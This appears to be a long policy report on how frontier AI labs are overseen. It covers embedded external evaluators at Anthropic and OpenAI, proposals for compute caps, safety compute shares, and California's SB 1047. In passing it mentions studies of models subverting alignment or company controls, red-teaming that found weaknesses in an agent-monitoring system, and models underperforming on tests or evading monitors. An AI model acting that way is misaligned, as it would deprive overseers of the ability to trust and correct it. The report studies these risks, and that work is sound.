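Earlier that month, Amodei had made the idea acceptable for a lab to support by including it in the first step of his pacing plan. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents and help assess both training and finished models. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access.

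### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would see that information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

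METR's six-person team has Anthropic hardware and a place to work. The team can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require the team to remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

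The importance of those details became clear three weeks later. METR staff had been at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The METR staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

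METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. A company might have preferred to keep these conclusions quiet. They prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's right to publish therefore had an effect outside the company, even though METR had no power within it.

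But readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since people worried about a race shouldn't want one lab's methods to spread to the others. It is also very broad here, because almost any good evidence about how AI accelerates research would be useful to somebody trying to do the same.

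METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore knew roughly how much evidence was withheld, but they couldn't check whether METR had interpreted it correctly. METR itself wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

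### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire both study the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls all four organisations "embedded assessors", but their jobs differ a good deal.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Main access | Most important limit |
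|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
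| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second only preliminarily agreed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | First phase covers a single training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the broadest assignment. It is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the company's controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion,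 but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule on conversations is stricter. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can't require OpenAI to answer, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR will choose what to look for within that run. Before this assessment, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR published that work in October.

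Goodfire's assignment is the hardest to describe as oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to debug and align models. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, but he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no.

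Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms most fully. From early December, Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, transcripts from earlier training and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They may request more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make public some refusals that would normally stay private. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

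The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is a serious restriction, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, it can tell OpenAI but not the public.

It can also tell the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns, so an evaluator's findings could lead to a blocked release. But that decision would rest with board members of OpenAI's own parent organisation. None of the four agreements, nor METR's with Anthropic, is known to give the evaluators any say over a release.

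### Did OpenAI give employee-like access?

Altman promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's pilots don't provide it. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

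These gaps are significant because an evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing". Evaluators can't request a document unless they know it exists, and they are much more likely to find out if they can read the staff's ordinary conversations. An employee with a worry might also hesitate to raise it if the evaluator then has to involve the company.

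OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This defense has some merit, because outsiders had rarely seen much of this kind of material, and a company has good reasons to run a limited trial before giving visitors full access to its systems. Still, OpenAI fell short of a standard set by Altman, who had chosen the phrase himself two months earlier.

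Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different commitment, made under a White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He read this as a possible retreat. The pledge is still unmet, but it is too early to call it withdrawn, because OpenAI hasn't abandoned it and Transluce expects broader and deeper access in a follow-up early in 2027.

Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI meets part of what Apollo asked for in September. It follows models through training, testing and internal use, which was Apollo's central demand, but Apollo's access is scoped, whereas it had asked for access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo accepted this diluted version of its proposal provided that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as "essential".

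### What the White House Accord added

The accord OpenAI cited is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Anthropic also signed it, and describes the relevant provision as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI's pilots satisfied this pledge.

It would be hard for companies not to comply with the accord, because a duty to partner with an evaluator doesn't specify how much the evaluator sees, what it may publish or what happens if it finds something alarming. METR's six people at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would both seem to count. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that dropped its evaluators would face embarrassment and perhaps an irritated administration, but no penalty under the accord. Its main contribution was probably to make outside evaluation a normal expectation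 for companies that might otherwise have ignored it.

### The US government did block two models

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a public authority that could block a model's release, a power no lab had given a private body. He wanted the United States to require frontier models to pass technical tests before release, as aircraft must before they carry passengers. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, arguing that nobody knew enough about the risks to write stricter ones well. Amodei now thought the evidence of those risks was undeniable.

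Under Amodei's proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testing would be done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. Amodei wanted that power limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

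Under the proposal, a private evaluator could test the model, but only the state could block its release.

The same month, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article on these events, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), treats them as a de facto licensing system. There was no official one. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release.

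The government did block a frontier model for nineteen days, but no lab had agreed to let it. The episode removes one argument against an outside veto, that nobody could enforce it against a company this size. It also shows why Amodei wanted limits. Officials can impose export controls without an independent test of the model's safety, and for reasons that have little to do with the four risks on his list. A government that can use them to pull a dangerous model off the market could also use them against a company it dislikes.

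### Should a private evaluator have a veto?

One argument for giving an organisation like METR a veto over releases is based on redactions. If the public can't see most of the evidence, public pressure is a poor substitute for a decision by someone who has seen it. Outside evaluators working inside a lab may be the only people who know what the lab knows and don't profit from the launch. Governments are slower, and few officials have the same experience. A veto would also give managers who expected a hostile examination a reason to fix problems beforehand.

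Gyges is unimpressed by the idea that METR could act as a check at all, partly because its access to Anthropic comes from Anthropic. A bank, by contrast, can't ask its supervisors to leave, because their power comes from the law. A contract could make a private veto somewhat firmer, but perhaps not by much. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, gives an evaluator the right to block releases but keeps the right to end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If the evaluator blocks an important model, Larkfield can give notice and release it three months later. The evaluator could only delay the release, though that would still be useful, because 90 days might be long enough to fix a serious flaw.

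A firmer veto would raise a problem of legitimacy. Stopping a model affects its users, the company's investors and possibly the balance of power between countries. Few people would want a small nonprofit to make that decision when voters can't remove its directors. The labs' chief executives, who make the decision now, are also unelected, and they have a large financial interest in releasing the model. A private veto therefore seems better than the status quo but worse than a veto held by an accountable public body.

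Liability would make outside evaluators reluctant to accept the power to block releases. An evaluator that blocked a harmless model could cost its developer enormous sums, and one that approved a dangerous model might be liable to the victims. METR had recently raised commitments of about $71 million, a large sum for a nonprofit but very little compared with a frontier lab's losses from a delayed product. A contract could protect the evaluator from the lab's claims, but it might not protect against claims from others. A company could also present an evaluator's decision not to block a model as proof that the model is safe.

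The most difficult objection is about competence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Financial auditors check accounts against agreed rules, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra proposes making the evidence public, because the field can't develop standards while it relies on judgements that nobody else can examine.

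She is persuasive about what should come first, but her argument doesn't favour leaving the decision with the lab, whose staff use the same immature science. If neither side can measure the risk reliably, an evaluator with no stake in the launch is at least less tempted to resolve every doubt in favour of releasing. The evaluators' security is a more reasonable concern. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but deeper access would make it a more attractive target.

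The last objection is capture, the tendency of inspectors to adopt the interests of those they inspect. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses payment from the labs, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on them for access.

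A veto would probably make capture worse as long as the labs choose their evaluators. A company loses little by inviting a strict evaluator who can only write reports, but it would have a strong reason to choose a more lenient one if the evaluator could block a release. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency would rate them highest. Amodei's June proposal partly addresses this by having the government authorise and inspect evaluators. If companies could still choose from the approved list, though, they might pick the easiest evaluator, so it would be safer for the government to assign one.

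Labs could give outside evaluators the power to require an answer without waiting for any of this. A lab could promise that if its evaluators raised a serious objection before a release, it would reply publicly and in writing before going ahead. The evaluators would need no legal authority over the company and wouldn't be responsible for the final decision. They would only have to show that a question about the model deserved a reply, not prove that the model was dangerous. The lab could still go ahead with the release, but it would have to explain itself while there was still time for someone to stop it. No frontier lab is known to have made even this limited promise.

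## What happened to proposals to cap or earmark computing power?

An evaluator with a veto would still have to judge what a model can do, using tests that nobody fully trusts. A limit on computing power, or compute, avoids that problem because anyone who knows how many chips a company is running, and for how long, can estimate the size of a training run before it finishes.

Compute is also hard to hide. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for limiting it in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay he last revised in March 2025. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he wrote that software crosses borders easily, but that the chips for advanced AI, much like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and very difficult to make. Unlike uranium, the chips can also help to enforce the rules, because they can report their location, refuse to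 connect to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. Aguirre thought a government could check compliance by dealing with a handful of firms, because so few companies make these chips.

He openly acknowledged the approach's weakness, which is that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and what a model can do is a proxy for how dangerous it is.

### Three proposed ceilings

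A week after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky dismissed its proposed six-month pause as far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), written for Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would cap the compute anyone could use for training, at a level he did not specify, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also track every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work), make no exceptions for militaries, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

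Aguirre proposed a starting cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, and a second cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. Anything above either cap would be prohibited until an international agreement raised it. The appendixes to his essay explain how to count the total computation. If a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the large one's training, so a lab could not get under the cap by copying its own larger model.

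Aguirre wanted the United States to first tell companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and large chip clusters would need regular permission from a remote regulator to keep computing. An international agency would eventually receive reports directly from the hardware. It could lower the cap if algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove their systems were safe.

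MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is far stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Members could change these thresholds later. The coalition would also track AI chips, verify how their owners used them, and restrict research into better algorithms.

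An H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that rate, reaching Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips, or roughly $9 billion of hardware at $30,000 a chip. Reaching MIRI's cap of 10^24 in the same time would take about 290 chips, or roughly $9 million. PauseAI's 2024 limit of 10^25 lies between them.

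Aguirre could set his cap so high because he meant it only to prevent superintelligence. He conceded that it would probably not stop less capable systems that were still dangerous, and wanted liability and licensing to deal with those. MIRI wanted to halt progress toward superintelligence much earlier and leave a wide margin for error. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, the online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, which would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather a few people lose interesting projects than risk a limit so high that, in their view, everyone dies.

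All three proposals were addressed to governments, but a lab could have adopted the substance of one by promising to keep its training runs below a published compute limit. No government has imposed a cap, and no frontier lab is known to have made such a promise, so the labs declined this request.

### Laws that count FLOP without limiting it

Governments did adopt training compute as a measure for deciding which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce that risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use a threshold of 10^26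 FLOP to identify which developers they cover.

| Measure | Figure | What happens above it | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Not given, but falling over time | Training banned worldwide | Tracking of all GPUs |
| Aguirre, 2025 version | 10^27 FLOP in total, 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement raises the cap | Controls built into chips, then an international agency |
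| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with monitoring from 10^22 | Chip tracking and checks on how owners use chips |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer notifies the Commission and manages risk | Mainly the developer's own figures |
| California and New York laws | 10^26 FLOP | Safety and disclosure duties | Mainly the developer's own figures |

These laws use numbers similar to those in the proposed caps, but their thresholds help governments decide which models to examine and don't limit how much compute a developer may use. A developer covered by California's law can train a model with 10^28 FLOP if it meets its duties under the law. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would make the same run illegal, however safe the model was.

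A mistake in the number also matters much less for a reporting law than for a cap. A reporting threshold that is too low makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms, but a cap that is too low prevents useful research. This makes it much easier for legislators to pick a number for a reporting law, and for a lab to support such a law, as Anthropic did with Senate Bill 53. Reporting laws are also easier to enforce, because a company has little reason to hide chips if it only has to describe its precautions, but a strong reason if a cap would stop its next model.

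A reporting law could still be a step toward a cap, since regulators can't enforce a limit on compute until they know who is using it. Aguirre's plan included registration for this reason. But the laws omit the cap itself, the part of his plan that would have limited how much compute anyone could use.

### Do better algorithms defeat a cap?

The main technical objection is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a result needs 10^26 FLOP today, it will need 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years. Here is what that means in H100s, with the same assumption about their speed as before:

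| Time | Compute needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4,800 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 130 |

A cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP would block this result today but permit it in about fifteen months. MIRI's cap of 10^24 would block it for just over two and a half years. Newer chips are faster than H100s, so the number of machines an inspector would have to find would fall even more quickly.

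Anthropic directly supported the objection on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the speed of its research.

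Aguirre's cap therefore looks very generous, since it began at more than ten times what most of these models used, although his broader way of counting would raise their totals. The reporting laws have the same problem. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believed its training was more efficient and more of its models fell between the two figures. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules they expect to affect them more than their rivals. But at a sixfold annual improvement, a tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

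Some people concluded that the disclosure was bad news for any treaty based on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter worried that computers too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another worried that secret projects would be easier than treaty designers had assumed. A third, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's phrase "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. His guess that Claude Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP is speculative, but his reading of Anthropic's wording is sound. It is relevant because the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities matters more to a treaty than the compute behind a typical product.

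### How a cap could still work

Supporters of caps had expected algorithms to improve, and all three proposals allowed the limit to change. In principle, a cap could fall as fast as the compute needed for a given result, but within two years inspectors would have to find clusters of 800 chips instead of 29,000. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book acknowledges that AI will not need enormous amounts of computing power forever. A falling cap can give people some extra years, and its supporters have to say how that time should be used.

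Even a fixed cap on computing power would slow AI progress. Suppose that without a cap, labs' training compute would quadruple each year and their algorithms would become six times more efficient. Training would then become 24 times more effective each year, and a hundredfold gain would take about a year and five months. With compute fixed, the same gain would take about two years and seven months. That delay of just over a year is much longer than the few months forecasters expected from Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

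Kaplan's disclosure weakens this argument somewhat. If labs can advance without making individual training runs much larger, a cap on run size would slow their progress less than in the example.

The sixfold rate is also uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training more efficient by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP now would still need more than 10^24 in seven years.

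Their experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, though, and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They also could not include the labs' secret methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) adds that many improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones, so small experiments may understate progress at the frontier. But this also strengthens the case for a low cap. If some of the best techniques help only in very large runs, a developer limited to small runs would lose much of their benefit, and the sixfold rate measured on frontier models would overstate how quickly anyone could catch up under the cap.

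MIRI tried to address the problem more directly by proposing to restrict algorithm research as well as compute. If researchers find fewer improvements, the cap doesn't need to fall as fast. Patel and Han's results suggest that the restriction would also have to cover work on training data, which may be harder to define and police because collecting and filtering text is an ordinary activity with many harmless uses.

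Another gap is that labs increasingly improve models after the first stage of training. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come partly from letting models use more compute when they answer. A cap on training alone would miss those gains, which is a good reason for Aguirre's second limit, on the speed at which models run.

### OpenAI and Anthropic suggested other measurements

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Lower loss usually means a more capable model. Labs would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This is quite close to a cap in form, and it automatically accounts for better algorithms, which lower the loss even when compute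 stays the same. But each lab would adopt the limits itself, without chip tracking or government involvement.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit on its own because it ignores reinforcement learning after pretraining. In his example, reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general ability (137 against 149). A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

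He also warned that labs could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. And if a rule restricted only pretraining, labs might rely more on intensive reinforcement learning, which he considered riskier because a badly designed reward can train a model to chase scores. He preferred to combine loss with measures of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models could evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI was speeding up research. Embedded evaluators would examine unreleased models.

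Kaplan's combination would probably track danger better than FLOP does, but it would be much harder for an outsider to check. A lab can change its loss by adjusting its training, and a model may underperform on a test, but a lab can understate its compute only by hiding machines or falsifying records of what they did. The campaigners had chosen compute because it required little trust in the labs, and both replacements would require more.

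### Limiting research compute instead of single runs

In the same disclosure that made single-run caps look weak, Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A rule could therefore limit the total compute a lab uses to make AI more capable, however it divides that total into runs.

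Tadepalli (2026) supports such a rule in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that METR had credited AI with some of the progress that came from this extra compute. He estimates that AI itself accounted for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. He models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI.

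*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a limit in which a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capabilities research from 66% to 20%. If the company's total compute and research labour stayed the same, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would slow to (20 ÷ 66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its former pace. The real slowdown might be larger, because the AI agents that do much of the research also need compute.

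In this example, the company could use 51% of its compute to serve customers, so slowing down would not have to leave expensive chips idle. This is an advantage over a pause and addresses part of the commercial objection, although customers might still leave for a rival with a better model.

Checking compliance would be harder than measuring one training run. Companies would log every job on their chips, with its purpose and the GPU-hours it used. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research.

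### Reserving a share for safety

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This asked much less of the labs than a cap, because a company could accept it and keep training larger models. The argument about careless rivals was therefore weaker here, though a competitor that spent less on safety would still have more to spend on other work.

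No frontier lab is known to have committed itself to a third. OpenAI made the most similar promise in July 2023, three months before the paper, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

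The words "to date" meant that the promise did not guarantee safety work a fifth of OpenAI's growing compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and tripled its supply each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. It could have kept its promise by reserving 20 units for the team every year, but the team would have received only 80 of 4,000 units over four years, or 2%, and 0.7% in the final year. Twenty units a year might still have been a lot for a new research team.

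Fortune reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who had co-led it, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI may have spent some of the compute on safety work elsewhere in the company, but by dissolving the team less than a year into a four-year commitment, it in effect withdrew the promise.

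Even if the team had survived, outsiders could not have checked whether it got its 20%, because OpenAI did not publish its total compute or how much the team used. Anthropic has since started to disclose more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published after Amodei's September call for pacing, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures. Neither step sets a minimum share of compute for safety.

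A binding minimum would need an agreed definition of safety work, and the labs have an incentive to choose a broad one. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell. A filter that blocks questions about weapons protects the public, but a lab may also need it before it can release the product. Under a loose definition, a company could count a third of its budget as safety spending by relabelling work it already does. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had asked for a share of the budget without saying how to separate safety work from product development.

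## What survived when safety groups turned to legislation?

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI gave its safety team the computing power it had promised, and had similar trouble checking promises that AI companies made to governments. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws.

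Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

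The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Meta scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 17% for protecting model weights, with eleven companies scoring zero, and 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with eight scoring zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Most of the commitments included no promise to publish anything, and a company has good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the companies that scored zero on security hardly develop models of their own. The low score on reporting flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

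Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, and breaking one carried no penalty. A law could provide both monitoring and penalties. In 2025, California state senator Scott Wiener made his second attempt to pass a bill on frontier AI, which his office said "codifies these voluntary commitments".

### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced his first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that back a bill and help it through the legislature, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. KQED reported that the Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center is a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice began as a youth movement for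 AI regulation.

The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP of training at a cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that passed in late August, gave developers five main duties:

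- Shutdown: before training began, build the ability to promptly stop the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control.
- Safety plan: write a detailed plan for preventing critical harms, follow it and publish a redacted copy.
- Release: do not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Audits: from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report.
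- Liability: if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, pay up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. Courts could add damages.

For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

The release ban was the strongest of these duties, because it would have applied regardless of what a company's policy allowed. But no official would have had to approve a model before launch. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's attorney general could then have asked a court to stop the release. The auditors would have had less power, since a company could have rejected their recommendations.

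The shutdown duty was milder than its opponents made it sound. A developer would have had to switch off only the copies of a model that it controlled, so Meta, which publishes its models' weights, would not have had to disable copies that other people had downloaded. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a business coalition, attacked the bill's "kill switches and full shutdown mandates".

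### What changed after the companies wrote in

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended the bill. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough about AI safety for the state to prescribe methods. It wanted each company to write its own safety plan, the state to punish companies that lied about their plans, and courts to hold a company partly responsible if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

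Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Here is how they compare with Anthropic's requests:

| Provision | Before the amendments | Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Division abolished; an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
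| Penalties before any harm | Broadly available | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Mostly limited to imminent threats, but courts can still issue orders |
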